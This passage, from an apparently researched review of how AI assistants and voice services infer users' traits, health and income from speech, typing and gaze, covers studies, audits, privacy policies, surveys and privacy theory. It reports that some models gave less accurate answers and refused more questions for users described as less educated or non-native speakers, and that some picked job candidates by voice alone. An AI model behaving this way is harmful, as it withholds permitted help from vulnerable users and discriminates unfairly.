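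A probe could be detecting information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal numbers to make the user seem, for example, wealthier or less educated. The model's answers changed, which is good evidence that it forms an estimate of the user and uses it in its answers. But AI-written users are likely to be stereotypes, and real people may be harder to classify. Education is also only a rough guide to expertise in a particular subject.

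Such an estimate can help a novice if the model uses it to give a simpler explanation, as Oviatt and Soulier wanted, but it can harm the user if it leads to a less accurate answer. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models factual multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

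The biographies described the user directly, so this experiment doesn't show that a model would infer the same things from someone's spelling or vocabulary and then answer worse. Chen and colleagues' probes make that plausible. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model may detect a trait from speech and show no sign of it. In *VoxSafeBench*, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 90% of children's voices when asked whether the speaker was a child or an adult. When given requests in the same voices, such as how to use a power drill, it took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its replies. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 83.1% of the children and adapted 39.5% of its replies. This is a child-safety failure, and it also means that users can't tell from an ordinary answer what a model can detect about them.

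In other cases, the voice clearly affected the answer. *VoxSafeBench* gave models two job candidates who read the same script in different voices, and asked who was more suitable. Qwen3-Omni chose the man as chief architect regardless of who spoke first. Gemini 3 Pro stayed neutral in 56.4% of English questions about occupations when a written description stated the candidates' sex or another demographic trait, but in 0.4% when only the voices differed. This was partly because the format pushed models to choose. Adding an explicit neutral option raised the average share of neutral answers to the voice questions from 2.8% to 14.3%, but in most cases the models still chose a candidate based on voice alone.

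## Audits and company documents on deployed assistants

A model that guesses a speaker's income in a research test may never do so in a product. Outsiders can't inspect an assistant's servers, but they can control the audio the assistant receives and look for effects, such as a new label in a user's advertising profile. The rest of the evidence comes from the companies' own policies, patents and announcements.

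### How an outside audit works

An auditor first opens new accounts so that earlier activity doesn't affect the results. Each account gets a persona, an invented user with a particular trait or interest, such as renting a home or following fashion. The auditor then plays questions to the assistant that such a person might ask. If the fashion account later has "fashion" in its profile, and an account that asked nothing does not, the questions are the likely cause.

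Auditors have two main ways to see the effects. Privacy laws in Europe and California let users request the data a company holds about them, including profiles, so an auditor can request the file for each account. The file shows the company's own labels, but only those it discloses. The auditor can also visit websites while logged in to the account and record the advertisements and, on some sites, how much advertisers bid to show them. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so bids can reveal uses of data that the file leaves out, but they also vary for many unrelated reasons.

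### Labels from Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri

For *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues put 24,530 queries to Google's, Amazon's and Apple's services over 20 months, mostly by voice but also on the web, and requested the stored profiles. In the main voice tests, in summer 2024, they used ten new accounts for each persona, each with its own phone number, and reset the phone or speaker before switching accounts.

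The researchers left 200 new Google accounts idle for a week, after which Google labelled 195 as homeowners without children and 194 as having a "moderately high income". They suspect that Google may have guessed this from the location of the network address.

Next, they asked questions designed to suggest a different label, such as "renter", and watched the profile for four weeks. If the label didn't appear, they asked extra questions on some accounts. The table gives the share of accounts that got the right label, for each persona that Google labelled correctly at least once.

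| Persona | Questions asked by voice | Same questions on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |
| Attending college | 0% | 60% |
| High school diploma | 0% | 20% |

The average is 34% for voice and 63% for the web. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give 48% for voice, but that figure excludes the two personas that scored zero. The web tests used only five accounts per persona, so a single account changes a score by 20 percentage points. The difference in speed is clearer. Correct labels took about two days to appear after web searches and 18 days after voice questions.

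Google never correctly labelled the other eight personas the researchers could test. It kept labelling all the parent personas "not parents" and kept assigning both the rich and the poor personas a moderately high income. So a Google profile in 2024 partly reflected what the user had asked and partly consisted of defaults that the user's questions did not change.

In spring 2023, voice questions produced the right label 80% of the time for four personas. By summer 2024 that dropped to about a quarter, and the labels took three times as long to appear. Google may have changed its system in between, which would also make the 2024 figures a poor guide to what it does now.

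Amazon's labels, which were for interests such as pet supplies or books, followed a much simpler pattern. General questions to Alexa never produced a label, but commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the right one every time, after about eight days. Shopping on Amazon's website worked just as well. On this evidence, asking Alexa about a potassium result would not have added a label to the user's advertising profile, while adding a low-potassium cookbook to a shopping list would probably have labelled the user as interested in books.

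The files from Apple contained no labels based on Siri. Siri sometimes uses Google to answer questions, so the researchers also linked Google accounts to the iPhone, but those profiles didn't change either. Apple's advertising policy allows it to infer users' interests, but it did not appear to be doing so from Siri requests.

Opting out appeared to work. The researchers turned off ad personalisation on Google accounts that already had labels, waited a week and turned it back on. Every label had changed to "not enough info" and stayed that way for four weeks. Google also lets users correct individual labels, which Amazon does not. After the researchers turned off interest-based advertising on Amazon and deleted the accounts' advertising data, they saw only generic advertisements. These tests can't show whether either company deleted the underlying recordings and queries, or stopped analysing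 them for other purposes.

### What advertisers bid for Alexa users

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2022) studied both ad bids and stored profiles. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, and kept one as a control. On each of the others, they installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Alexa's add-on apps) from one category, such as dating, religion or wine. A computer-generated voice then spoke each skill's sample commands. Finally, the researchers visited popular websites from a browser logged in to each account.

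Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers used the skills, each of the nine personas had a higher median bid than the control, from about twice as high for health and fitness to five times as high for pets and animals. The difference was statistically significant for six personas.

The figure in the paper's abstract, bids up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the average bid for the control. It is a poor summary of the results, since the overall difference for that persona was not significant. Each category also had only one account, so an unrelated difference between accounts could have affected the bids, though this is less likely because the bids were similar before the skills were in use.

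Amazon's files confirmed that it was inferring interests from Alexa use, though not very well. Amazon listed the fashion persona under fashion and beauty, a reasonable match. It first listed the health and fitness persona under electronics and DIY, and later only under DIY. For six of the nine personas, Amazon returned no interests.

Two of those six were dating and religion, yet both attracted significantly higher bids. Amazon's files may have been incomplete, or advertisers may have learned about the accounts in some other way. The researchers found that 41 outside companies shared their own identifiers for the browser with Amazon and exchanged identifiers with 247 others. Either way, an empty file is not good evidence that nobody has a profile of the user. This also weakens the reassuring result for Siri, which rests mainly on what Apple disclosed.

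The advertisements were harder to interpret. An account with a skill about essential oils got an advertisement for essential oils, and one with a Dyson skill got an advertisement for a Dyson vacuum cleaner. But only the religion account got advertisements for Amazon's Kindle and for a Wi-Fi router, for no obvious reason.

When Iqbal and colleagues did this research, Amazon said in its privacy policy that it collected data when people talked to Alexa. The researchers could not find a clear statement, there or in the pages about Alexa, that Amazon used this data to target advertisements, although it was already doing so. Amazon added such a statement after they released their findings.

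### Whether the voice itself mattered

Neither audit shows that a company inferred anything from the sound of a voice. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used recordings of the same author's voice for every persona, and Iqbal and colleagues used synthetic speech. The differences between accounts must therefore have come from the words spoken or from records of which skills and commands the accounts had used.

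The audits don't rule it out either. The labels in Google's profiles covered things like marriage, education and home ownership, and the audits didn't test the traits that classifiers detect most reliably from a voice, such as sex. A company could also infer a trait and use it without listing it in a profile.

A better test would reverse the design by asking the same questions in many different voices. If accounts with older-sounding voices then received different labels, advertisements or answers, the voice would be the most likely cause. *VoxSafeBench* compared voices in a similar way, but it tested AI models rather than finished products. Testing a product this way would require many speakers and accounts, but no access to the company's servers.

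A patent on voice analysis is good evidence that someone at the company thought the idea could be valuable, but hardly any evidence that its voice assistant uses it, although patents are sometimes cited that way. Companies patent many things they never build. *Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2020) notes that Amazon has patented a way to determine users' emotions or mental health from their voices. Iqbal and colleagues mention an Amazon patent on using voice recordings to target advertisements, but report that the company was not directly doing so.

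Both audits also tested assistants built mainly for short commands, so the results may not carry over to newer assistants. People tell a chatbot much more, and a model that takes in sound directly could respond to someone's tone without a separate profiling system.

### What privacy policies permit

The best-known mention of typing behaviour in an assistant's policy is from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In early 2025, the policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical information the company collected, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*. The article treats this as keystroke logging, which usually means recording what someone types, but the phrase more naturally describes keystroke dynamics, the timing of the keys. DeepSeek already receives the text of every prompt, so the new information would be the timing.

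Kim (2025) reported in *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* that South Korea's intelligence service had found DeepSeek was collecting "excessive" data, including keystrokes. Within days, DeepSeek published a revised policy that no longer listed keyboard input patterns, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*.

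In its current policy, dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) states that its services are "not designed or intended" to process sensitive data, including biometric and health data. It also tells users in Europe that it may monitor "interactions and usage across your devices" to improve its technology. Both statements can be true if DeepSeek doesn't count typing rhythm as biometric data, so the first is a weaker guarantee than it may seem.

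It remains unclear whether DeepSeek ever analysed anyone's typing. Some websites use typing rhythm only to tell people from bots, so the phrase about typing in DeepSeek's policy didn't prove that the company was estimating users' age or health. The collection may also have continued after the company deleted the phrase.

Policies also limit how long a company keeps data, which affects what it can infer about users. In *Bing revises its data retention policy*, Duong (2026) compared the versions before and after 1 April 2026. Microsoft had removed a 13-month limit on keeping data for personalised advertising, which had applied unless the user agreed to longer retention. It had also removed a paragraph under which it deleted network addresses from stored searches after six months and session identifiers after 18 months.

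Those months matter because White and colleagues' Parkinson's classifier did much better with 18 months of Bing logs than with six. The new policy removes a written limit on how much search history would be available to anyone at Microsoft who wanted to look for disease in it. This doesn't mean that Microsoft now keeps searches for longer, let alone that it is looking for disease in them.

A policy can also rule out particular uses. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reviewed Google's policy, it excluded race, religion, sexual orientation and health from ad targeting. A promise like this is easier to enforce than a general statement about respecting privacy, but it covers only advertising, so Google could still estimate a user's health for another purpose without breaking it.

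### Age, advertising and memory

Age is the clearest example of a trait that a major assistant estimates from behaviour. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. The signals it listed included how long the account had existed, the times of day the user was active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Adults whom the system wrongly classifies as minors can prove their age to regain the full service.

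These signals are much coarser than the timing of individual keys, but they can still be informative. Time of day, for example, seemed to be informative in Moon and colleagues' study of phone typing. The signals could also lead the system to mistake an adult student who keeps a teenager's hours for a teenager. OpenAI has at least told users about the age estimate and given them a way to correct it, which is more than Amazon did for the interests it inferred from Alexa.

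A company can also ask users for information instead of inferring it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), from July the company may ask users of its assistant Claude to confirm their age or identity. Asking avoids a hidden guess, but users may have to hand over more sensitive information, such as proof of identity. A company that asks only users who seem young has still estimated their age first.

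In December 2025, Meta began using people's interactions with its AI tools to personalise advertisements and other content on Facebook and Instagram. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that users in the United States could not opt out, and that Meta did not apply the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

This is stronger evidence than a clause that only permits such use, because the change has taken effect. It does not show which parts of an interaction Meta uses. An advertiser could learn from the words alone that someone is worried about their heart. "Interactions" could also include how a person speaks, but the term is not evidence that Meta analyses tone of voice.

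Anthropic, by contrast, says that Claude has no advertisements and that it doesn't sell users' data, although the July changes mention tailoring recommendations in its own messages and promotions. If users choose to let the company train its models on their conversations, it keeps the data for five years.

Memory features carry information from one conversation to the next. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, describe an assistant that looks up a user's medical details to account for allergies before recommending a restaurant. The user might be glad of a safe recommendation, or might not expect the assistant to consult health information for this purpose. If the answer mentions only the restaurant, the user would not find out that the assistant had done so.

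An assistant's behaviour can also reveal information. If an assistant stores the potassium result and starts leaving bananas and potatoes out of its recipes, a relative who shares the tablet could guess that something is wrong, even though no answer has mentioned a blood test. Salha-Galvan and Xu point out that an appointment, an old conversation and a later recommendation may each look harmless but together reveal that someone is having medical treatment.

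They argue that audits should therefore follow an assistant over many conversations and examine what it retrieves, shares with other services and keeps, as well as what it answers. An outside auditor could follow an assistant over time by using long-running persona accounts. The voice audits watched each account for only about a month, which is probably too short to test a feature meant to work for years. Examining what the assistant retrieves, shares and keeps requires the company's cooperation, because an auditor using a persona account can't see which stored facts the assistant looked up before it replied.

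### Glasses and headsets

Glasses with a built-in assistant raise many of the same problems and add a camera. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) announced Google's protections for glasses that run its Gemini assistant, and *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes them in detail. A light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for their gallery, and the glasses are supposed to stop recording if someone covers it. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses are supposed to remove bystanders' faces before the model processes the image. Google keeps these images out of the user's Gemini history and does not use them to train AI or target advertisements.

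Pogorelec stresses that several of these features are only "designed to" work, and advises organisations to test the tamper detection, face removal and microphones before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. Private AI Compute, Google's more secure system for processing data on its servers, was not yet available on the glasses in November 2026. Some other protections are rules rather than technology. For example, wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who does.

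Most of this protects bystanders or the wearer's surroundings, but it does much less to prevent inferences about the wearer. By default, the microphones focus on the wearer's voice. This helps keep out other people's conversations, but also gives Google a cleaner recording of the wearer, from which a classifier might estimate their age or mood. The promise not to use camera images for advertising doesn't cover that recording.

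Wearers of Apple's Vision Pro headset select things by looking at them and tapping two fingers together, so the headset has to track their eyes all the time. Apple says the headset processes this data itself and sends apps and websites only what the wearer selects, not where they looked beforehand. If this works as described, an assistant in an ordinary app could detect that a patient had opened a link about heart rhythm, but not that they had first looked back at the words "cardiac arrest" six times.

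## What users expect, and when an inference intrudes on privacy

Apple keeps data about where wearers look on the headset, which protects them from inferences that many of them have probably never thought about. This lack of awareness makes public opinion hard to study, because researchers usually have to explain what a signal can reveal before asking how people feel about it, and the explanation can change the answers.

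### What people know about their own signals

For *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022) surveyed 683 UK adults in mid-2020. The sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 by age and sex. Participants watched a video of under two minutes explaining that companies could estimate a speaker's age, mood, health and other traits from how they speak. The researchers then asked whether participants had already known this.

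Nearly half of respondents (48.2%) said they had been at least somewhat aware that a recording could reveal sex and age, but only 18.7% said the same about physical and mental health. About 42% had never consciously thought about the subject. Even among respondents with a lot of professional experience in data mining, 43% of answers were "not at all" or only "slightly" aware. True awareness may be even lower, because people who have just learned something often feel they knew it all along.

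About 39% of respondents were slightly worried or not worried at all, and 41% were quite or very worried. Their concern depended on the trait. If a company inferred their mental health without their awareness, 60.8% would be quite or very concerned, compared with 31.3% for sex and age. However, the technology infers sex from a voice far more reliably than illness.

Kröger and colleagues attribute the lack of worry largely to ignorance, since none of the unworried participants gave what the researchers considered a solid justification. Some were wrong about the facts, for example in assuming that companies always anonymise recordings. But others said that convenience was worth some loss of privacy, which is a value judgement rather than a factual error.

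People also find it hard to predict what their words reveal. In *Beyond PII* (2025), US adults struggled to judge which of eight private attributes a language model could infer from innocuous texts, and to rewrite texts to prevent those inferences.

### Purpose, recipient and benefit

*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 124 people about sharing eye-tracking data. More than 80% would share it for the early detection of diseases such as Alzheimer's or Parkinson's. Most would also share it for hands-free control of a device, but a clear majority refused to share it with services that help with shopping or detect interests. When the researchers added that a service might be able to infer sexual preference, gender, race or identity, most people no longer wanted to share. The participants were 28 years old on average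 and two-thirds had a postgraduate degree, so the percentages are weak evidence about the general public.

Health is therefore the information people most want such systems to detect and most fear a company detecting. The two surveys are compatible because Steil and colleagues described a service that people could choose to use, while Kröger and colleagues described a company acting without people's knowledge.

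In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,015 people in the United States and Germany. They asked how comfortable people would be if an assistant on augmented reality glasses or a phone could determine eleven things about them, including stress, depression and sexual preference. They randomly varied how long the assistant kept the data, who received it, and whether the use sounded helpful.

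For all eleven inferences, people were more comfortable when the use sounded more beneficial. They were less comfortable if friends, colleagues, company employees or the public could see the data than if it stayed on the device. Storing it in the app's cloud made no clear difference, except for inferences about sexual preference. Keeping data for a month caused no more concern than keeping it for a day, but keeping it indefinitely increased concern about five of the eleven inferences. People in Germany were generally less comfortable than people in the United States, but the two samples also differed in other ways, including age, with the German participants about 14 years younger on average.

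The effect of benefit partly reflects who learns of the inference. In the helpful version of the heart-condition question, the assistant told the user they might have a heart condition and suggested seeing a doctor, whereas in the unhelpful version it informed the user's insurer and employer.

Most of these participants had never owned augmented reality glasses. Other recent studies of glasses include current wearers but focus on filming. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 people who might be near a wearer. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance and crowds could stop others from noticing the recording light. These studies don't establish what wearers think about inferences from their own eyes or voice.

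A much smaller study, *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026), looked closely at who receives the data. During the pandemic, the researchers interviewed five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York and had used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen, for at least five weeks. They showed participants cards naming a type of data, a recipient and sometimes a condition, and asked whether sending that data to that recipient would be appropriate.

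All five participants thought it appropriate to send their doctor their answers to a health questionnaire, but none thought it appropriate to send them to an Amazon employee or contractor. Four would let Amazon have a list of interests compiled from their use of Alexa, though one of them had reservations. None would let their doctor have the list. One woman explained that she might be on a dating site and not want her doctor to know.

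She had said earlier that she didn't care what anyone found out about her, so a simple question about privacy would have missed her objections. Most of the five also thought of Amazon as a shop or delivery service and didn't realise that its employees might have access to what they asked Alexa, so it's hard to see how they could have given meaningful consent. But the participants found even this short exercise exhausting, and one called it "worse than going to school", so asking for consent to every flow of data would be impractical.

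### Reactions to real inferences

Hypothetical questions can't show how people feel when a system presents them with a conclusion about themselves. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draws further conclusions from them. Eighteen regular users each rated about twelve conclusions, half chosen by the users themselves and half chosen by the tool as especially sensitive. The tool used only chat text, and OpenAI does not necessarily draw the same conclusions.

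Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one of the 215 conclusions. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for intrusive conclusions that didn't surprise them. When a conclusion was both intrusive and surprising, people objected more to how the system could have reached it than to the conclusion itself.

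Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the conclusions to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or outside tools acting on them (2.34). The questions changed both the recipient and the use at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. The participants were also heavy users willing to put their chat history through such a tool, and more private people would probably have been less comfortable.

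None of these studies measured what people did afterwards. Kröger and colleagues came closest by asking people before and after the video how interested they were in using a voice assistant. Among the 151 people who had been at least somewhat interested, interest fell from 3.97 to 3.20 out of 5. This drop probably overstates the effect, because people selected for giving high answers tend to give lower ones the next time. Interest differed very little between two separate groups, one asked before the video and one after, but many of those people were not interested to begin with, so their interest could not fall.

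Continued use doesn't prove acceptance either. Several participants in both the UK and the New York research were resigned to losing their privacy and saw no reasonable alternative. Most of what researchers know comes from a few countries. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) found that 94% of the studies with human participants had recruited wholly or mainly in North America and Europe.

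### The argument that inference intrudes

Surveys can establish what people dislike, but people can dislike something harmless or fail to notice something harmful. The argument that inference from interaction signals intrudes on privacy has four premises:

1. The user provides the signal for one purpose, such as getting an answer.
2. The user has little control over much of the signal.
3. The inference reveals something the user did not choose to disclose.
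4. Having that information gives the holder power over the user.

Many of Monteiro and colleagues' participants acknowledged typing the prompts but did not accept that every prompt was evidence about who they were. One had brainstormed for an acting course, and the tool inferred that acting was a personal interest.

The philosophical paper *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an opposing view, the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating a right to privacy. Under this principle, a company that is allowed to hear a question about potassium is also allowed to work out the speaker's age from it.

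Whether an inference intrudes on privacy depends largely on what the company has legitimately obtained. A plumber let into a kitchen can hardly help noticing letters on the table, but he hasn't been invited to read them. Inferring illness from typing is more like reading the letters, because someone has to collect labelled data and train a classifier to do it. The comparison is less convincing for general-purpose AI models, which may form an estimate of the user without anyone asking for one, as Chen and colleagues' probes suggested.

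Steil and colleagues point out that people mostly don't control their eye movements consciously and can't remember them in detail afterwards, so they can't learn from their mistakes. *REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025), a study of how eye-tracking researchers think about ethics, gives the same reason for concern. A tremor is even harder to control. Other signals are easier to change. People can type more slowly or soften an accent, and *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (Gumusel, Zhou and Sanfilippo, 2024) cites an experiment in which participants managed to influence a chatbot's assessment of their personality.

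When people can't control a signal, they lose the usual way of keeping something private, which is to withhold it. A patient who wants to hide that they take lisinopril can leave the drug out of a spoken question, but they can't ask the question without using their voice. This lack of control doesn't make an inference intrusive by itself, since noticing that a friend is blushing doesn't wrong them.

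**Disclosure.** An inference reveals a fact only if it is correct, and many inferences in laboratory and model tests were barely more accurate than guesses. Some traits are also hardly secret, such as a speaker's sex, which anyone who hears the voice can usually tell. The claim that an inference discloses something private is most convincing for a hidden trait that a system can detect fairly well, such as early Parkinson's disease from months of search data.

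When an inference is wrong, people object to being misrepresented rather than found out. In Monteiro and colleagues' data, participants judged 22 of the 215 conclusions uncomfortable and inaccurate, and 15 uncomfortable but accurate.

A company can gain power from an inference even if it is false, as long as someone acts on it. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, note that third parties have used Facebook data to decide whether people are eligible for loans. A false inference can still lead a lender to refuse a loan. But some inferences give hardly any power. If an assistant uses an estimate of the user's expertise to explain potassium more simply and then discards it, little remains that could be used against the user.

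The argument is therefore strong against a company that secretly detects a user's tremor and tells an insurer, but weak against one that briefly adapts an answer. In cases between these, its strength depends more on how one decides which purposes are acceptable.

### Three accounts and three cases

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where the norms of the setting determine what is appropriate. Describing a flow requires specifying who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The five New Yorkers reasoned similarly when they trusted their doctor with information about their health but not about their hobbies.

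Cuadra and colleagues compare an assistant to a telephone, because the recipient is the company at the other end, not the assistant itself. Their participants, however, tended to think of the assistant as the listener, and one said she trusted hers more than "a lot of people".

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who work on law and ethics at Oxford, focus on the inference itself rather than the flow of data. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, which either damage privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The right would add to existing legal rights, which they consider much weaker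 for inferences than for the data behind them.

Heller (2020), in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep*, coined the term "biometric psychography" for a problem in virtual and augmented reality, where a system pairs bodily data, such as pupil size, with whatever a person was looking at to work out what they like or want. Laws on biometric data mostly concern who someone is rather than inferences of this kind. The Atlantic Council's *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2021), an announcement of a talk by Heller, compares these inferences to mind reading. That overstates what the technology can currently do, given how often Hadar and colleagues' best model misjudged what readers were looking for.

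The table applies each account to three cases.

| Case | Contextual integrity | Reasonable inferences | Biometric psychography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying one answer for a novice | Acceptable; a pharmacist would do the same | Needs little justification, as no important decision depends on it | Relevant only if the estimate came from the body, such as from gaze |
| Storing "low maths ability" | Acceptable in a tutoring program the user chose; a likely violation if it reaches an employer | Hard to justify, as the label is vague and hard to verify | Relevant only if it came from bodily reactions to the problems |
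| Flagging a tremor | Acceptable if the user asked for the check and only they find out | "Shaky hand" might be reliable enough; "Parkinson's" would not | A marginal case, as a tremor isn't a reaction to what is on the screen |

The accounts differ most over the stored label. Suppose a tutoring program labels a student bad at maths because they pause a lot and press hard with the pen. Storing that label is not generally a violation under contextual integrity, since teachers keep records of their pupils' ability. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test would require evidence that pauses and pen pressure measure ability, and the best available evidence comes from 18 teenagers. The test would also treat "low maths ability", which the student can hardly disprove, differently from "got four of these ten problems wrong", which they can check.

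When a system flags a tremor, the wording matters as much as who receives it. In White and Horvitz's clicking test, 60% of the people with a shaky cursor said their hands shook, so a message that says "your cursor seems to be shaking" would be defensible. If a system like the phone-typing model screened ordinary users, a message about Parkinson's would be wrong for nearly everyone who received it.

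Each account also has a weakness. New technology often has no settled norms, and people may come to accept a practice because companies have made it normal. Contextual integrity is meant to avoid this problem by judging a flow of information on whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting. But a stated purpose can persuade people too easily. One of the New York participants first objected to an exercise app having information about when she exercised, then changed her mind when a card suggested that the information might help the app's makers create more exercises.

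The right to reasonable inferences relies on companies to justify their own conduct, and outsiders might struggle to check their claims about accuracy. The concept of biometric psychography covers a kind of data that the law may overlook, but it doesn't provide a way to judge which uses are wrong. Heller adds a separate framework for that judgement, based on privacy and human rights.

### Which harms have evidence behind them

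Gumusel and colleagues summarise a classification by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, which divides privacy harms into physical, economic, reputational, discrimination, relationship, psychological and autonomy harms. A classification can help people recognise a harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm has happened. The evidence of harm from interaction signals varies a lot.

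Wrong inferences are the best-documented problem. Researchers have found high error rates for most traits, and users sometimes notice the errors. For example, Danry and colleagues' assistant classified some readers as confused when they were only checking something, and the readers noticed. Errors also burden users of at least one deployed system, ChatGPT, where adults mistaken for minors have to prove their age. There is less evidence of serious harm, partly because someone who loses an opportunity over a hidden label may never find out.

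Experiments provide good evidence of unequal treatment. Models have given less accurate answers to users described as less educated, and have chosen between job candidates by voice alone. The loan decisions that Wachter and Mittelstadt mention are real, but they were based on Facebook data, not voice or typing. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed assistant treats people worse because of an inference from how they speak or move.

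The evidence on exposure is mainly about recordings. Cuadra and colleagues note that Alexa stores them by default, including the speaker's tone and any background noise, and that anyone with the Amazon account password can listen. For example, a daughter who set up her father's speaker could hear how he sounded when he asked about his potassium. The audits of voice assistants found no company disclosing a health condition inferred from someone's voice. But people do feel exposed by accurate inferences. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study felt that a conclusion about legal records and gender identity was "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate.

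Manipulation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit their health problems or insecurities. Iqbal and colleagues found that advertisers bid more to reach people after they had used Alexa, which is evidence of targeting. Evidence of manipulation would also have to show that a company used an inferred weakness to get people to do something they would otherwise have rejected.

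The evidence for self-censorship is weaker still. The fall in interest after Kröger and colleagues' video suggests that some people might avoid voice assistants if they knew more, but the survey included no follow-up. One of the New York participants preferred asking Alexa to asking her family because it didn't judge her, and she didn't want others to think her "crazy". If she learned that a company could build a profile from her questions, she might stop asking them, which would be a loss to her even if nobody ever looked at the profile.

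### The case for inference

People make inferences like these in every conversation. Kröger and colleagues note that listeners are fairly good at judging age, sex, emotion and drunkenness from a person's voice. A good pharmacist would slow down if a customer sounded frightened by a blood test result, and would explain potassium differently to a nurse. Few people would call this an invasion of privacy, and many would be annoyed by a pharmacist who didn't do it.

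In a study by Danry and colleagues, readers remembered slightly more when the assistant could track their gaze. Adaptation can also help people who find technology difficult to use. Seymour and colleagues point out that voice assistants suit many blind people but fail many who have difficulty with speech, language or hearing. A system that recognised long pauses as part of how someone speaks could wait rather than cut them off. Users could instead turn this on in a settings menu, but they would have to find the setting, and it would record their difficulty more explicitly than an adjustment that lasts for one conversation.

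Users may also welcome health warnings. Participants in Steil and colleagues' survey were keen on early detection, and people in both countries surveyed by Bozkir and colleagues rated a warning about a possible heart condition as beneficial on average. But neither survey appears to have told people how often such a warning would be wrong. People who like the idea of early detection might feel differently about a system that wrongly warns 25 healthy people for every patient it finds.

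The usual reply to this defence is that machines differ from pharmacists in persistence, scale and secrecy. The difference in persistence rebuts part of the defence. A pharmacist soon forgets that a customer sounded frightened, while a company can keep the estimate for years and combine it with others. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted the system to discard its conclusions when the task ended, and one complained that it treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory". But doctors and teachers also keep records, and a learner may not want to start again every day. Persistence is a reason to limit what a system stores and who can use it, but it is no objection to an estimate that the system discards after answering.

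Scale matters less to any one person. A patient is no more exposed because the system has also assessed a million others, but scale does make it harder for them to go elsewhere. A pharmacist who mistakes a foreign accent for ignorance affects one shop's customers, whereas a popular assistant with the same fault would talk down to people with that accent everywhere. One advantage of scale is that researchers can test a single system with thousands of voices and the company can correct it for everyone, neither of which is possible with thousands of pharmacists.

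Secrecy seems to be the strongest reason to treat an assistant's inferences differently from a pharmacist's. Customers can see the pharmacist, have a fair idea of what he can tell from their voice, and can correct him if he starts explaining something they already know. Users of an assistant often can't tell that it has made an estimate. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, people's comfort differed greatly between surprising and unsurprising conclusions, which also suggests that secrecy is much of what they mind. But people judge each other silently too, and participants in Bozkir and colleagues' study were more comfortable with a machine having their data than with another person seeing it, though they might have felt differently about a machine that reported to an insurer.

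Telling users about an inference would remove the secrecy and let them correct mistakes, but it would not give them control over the signal. Someone whose hand shakes can't stop it shaking after reading a notice, so the notice is of limited use to them unless they can also turn off the analysis and still use the assistant.

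## Tests of technical safeguards

Someone whose hand shakes could turn off the analysis if the assistant offers that setting. Designers can also protect users without relying on that setting, by having the system record less, process the signal on the user's own device, pass on only events such as a selection, or alter the signal before anyone analyses it. These measures limit what a model receives, whereas refusal training limits only what it outputs.

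### Collecting less

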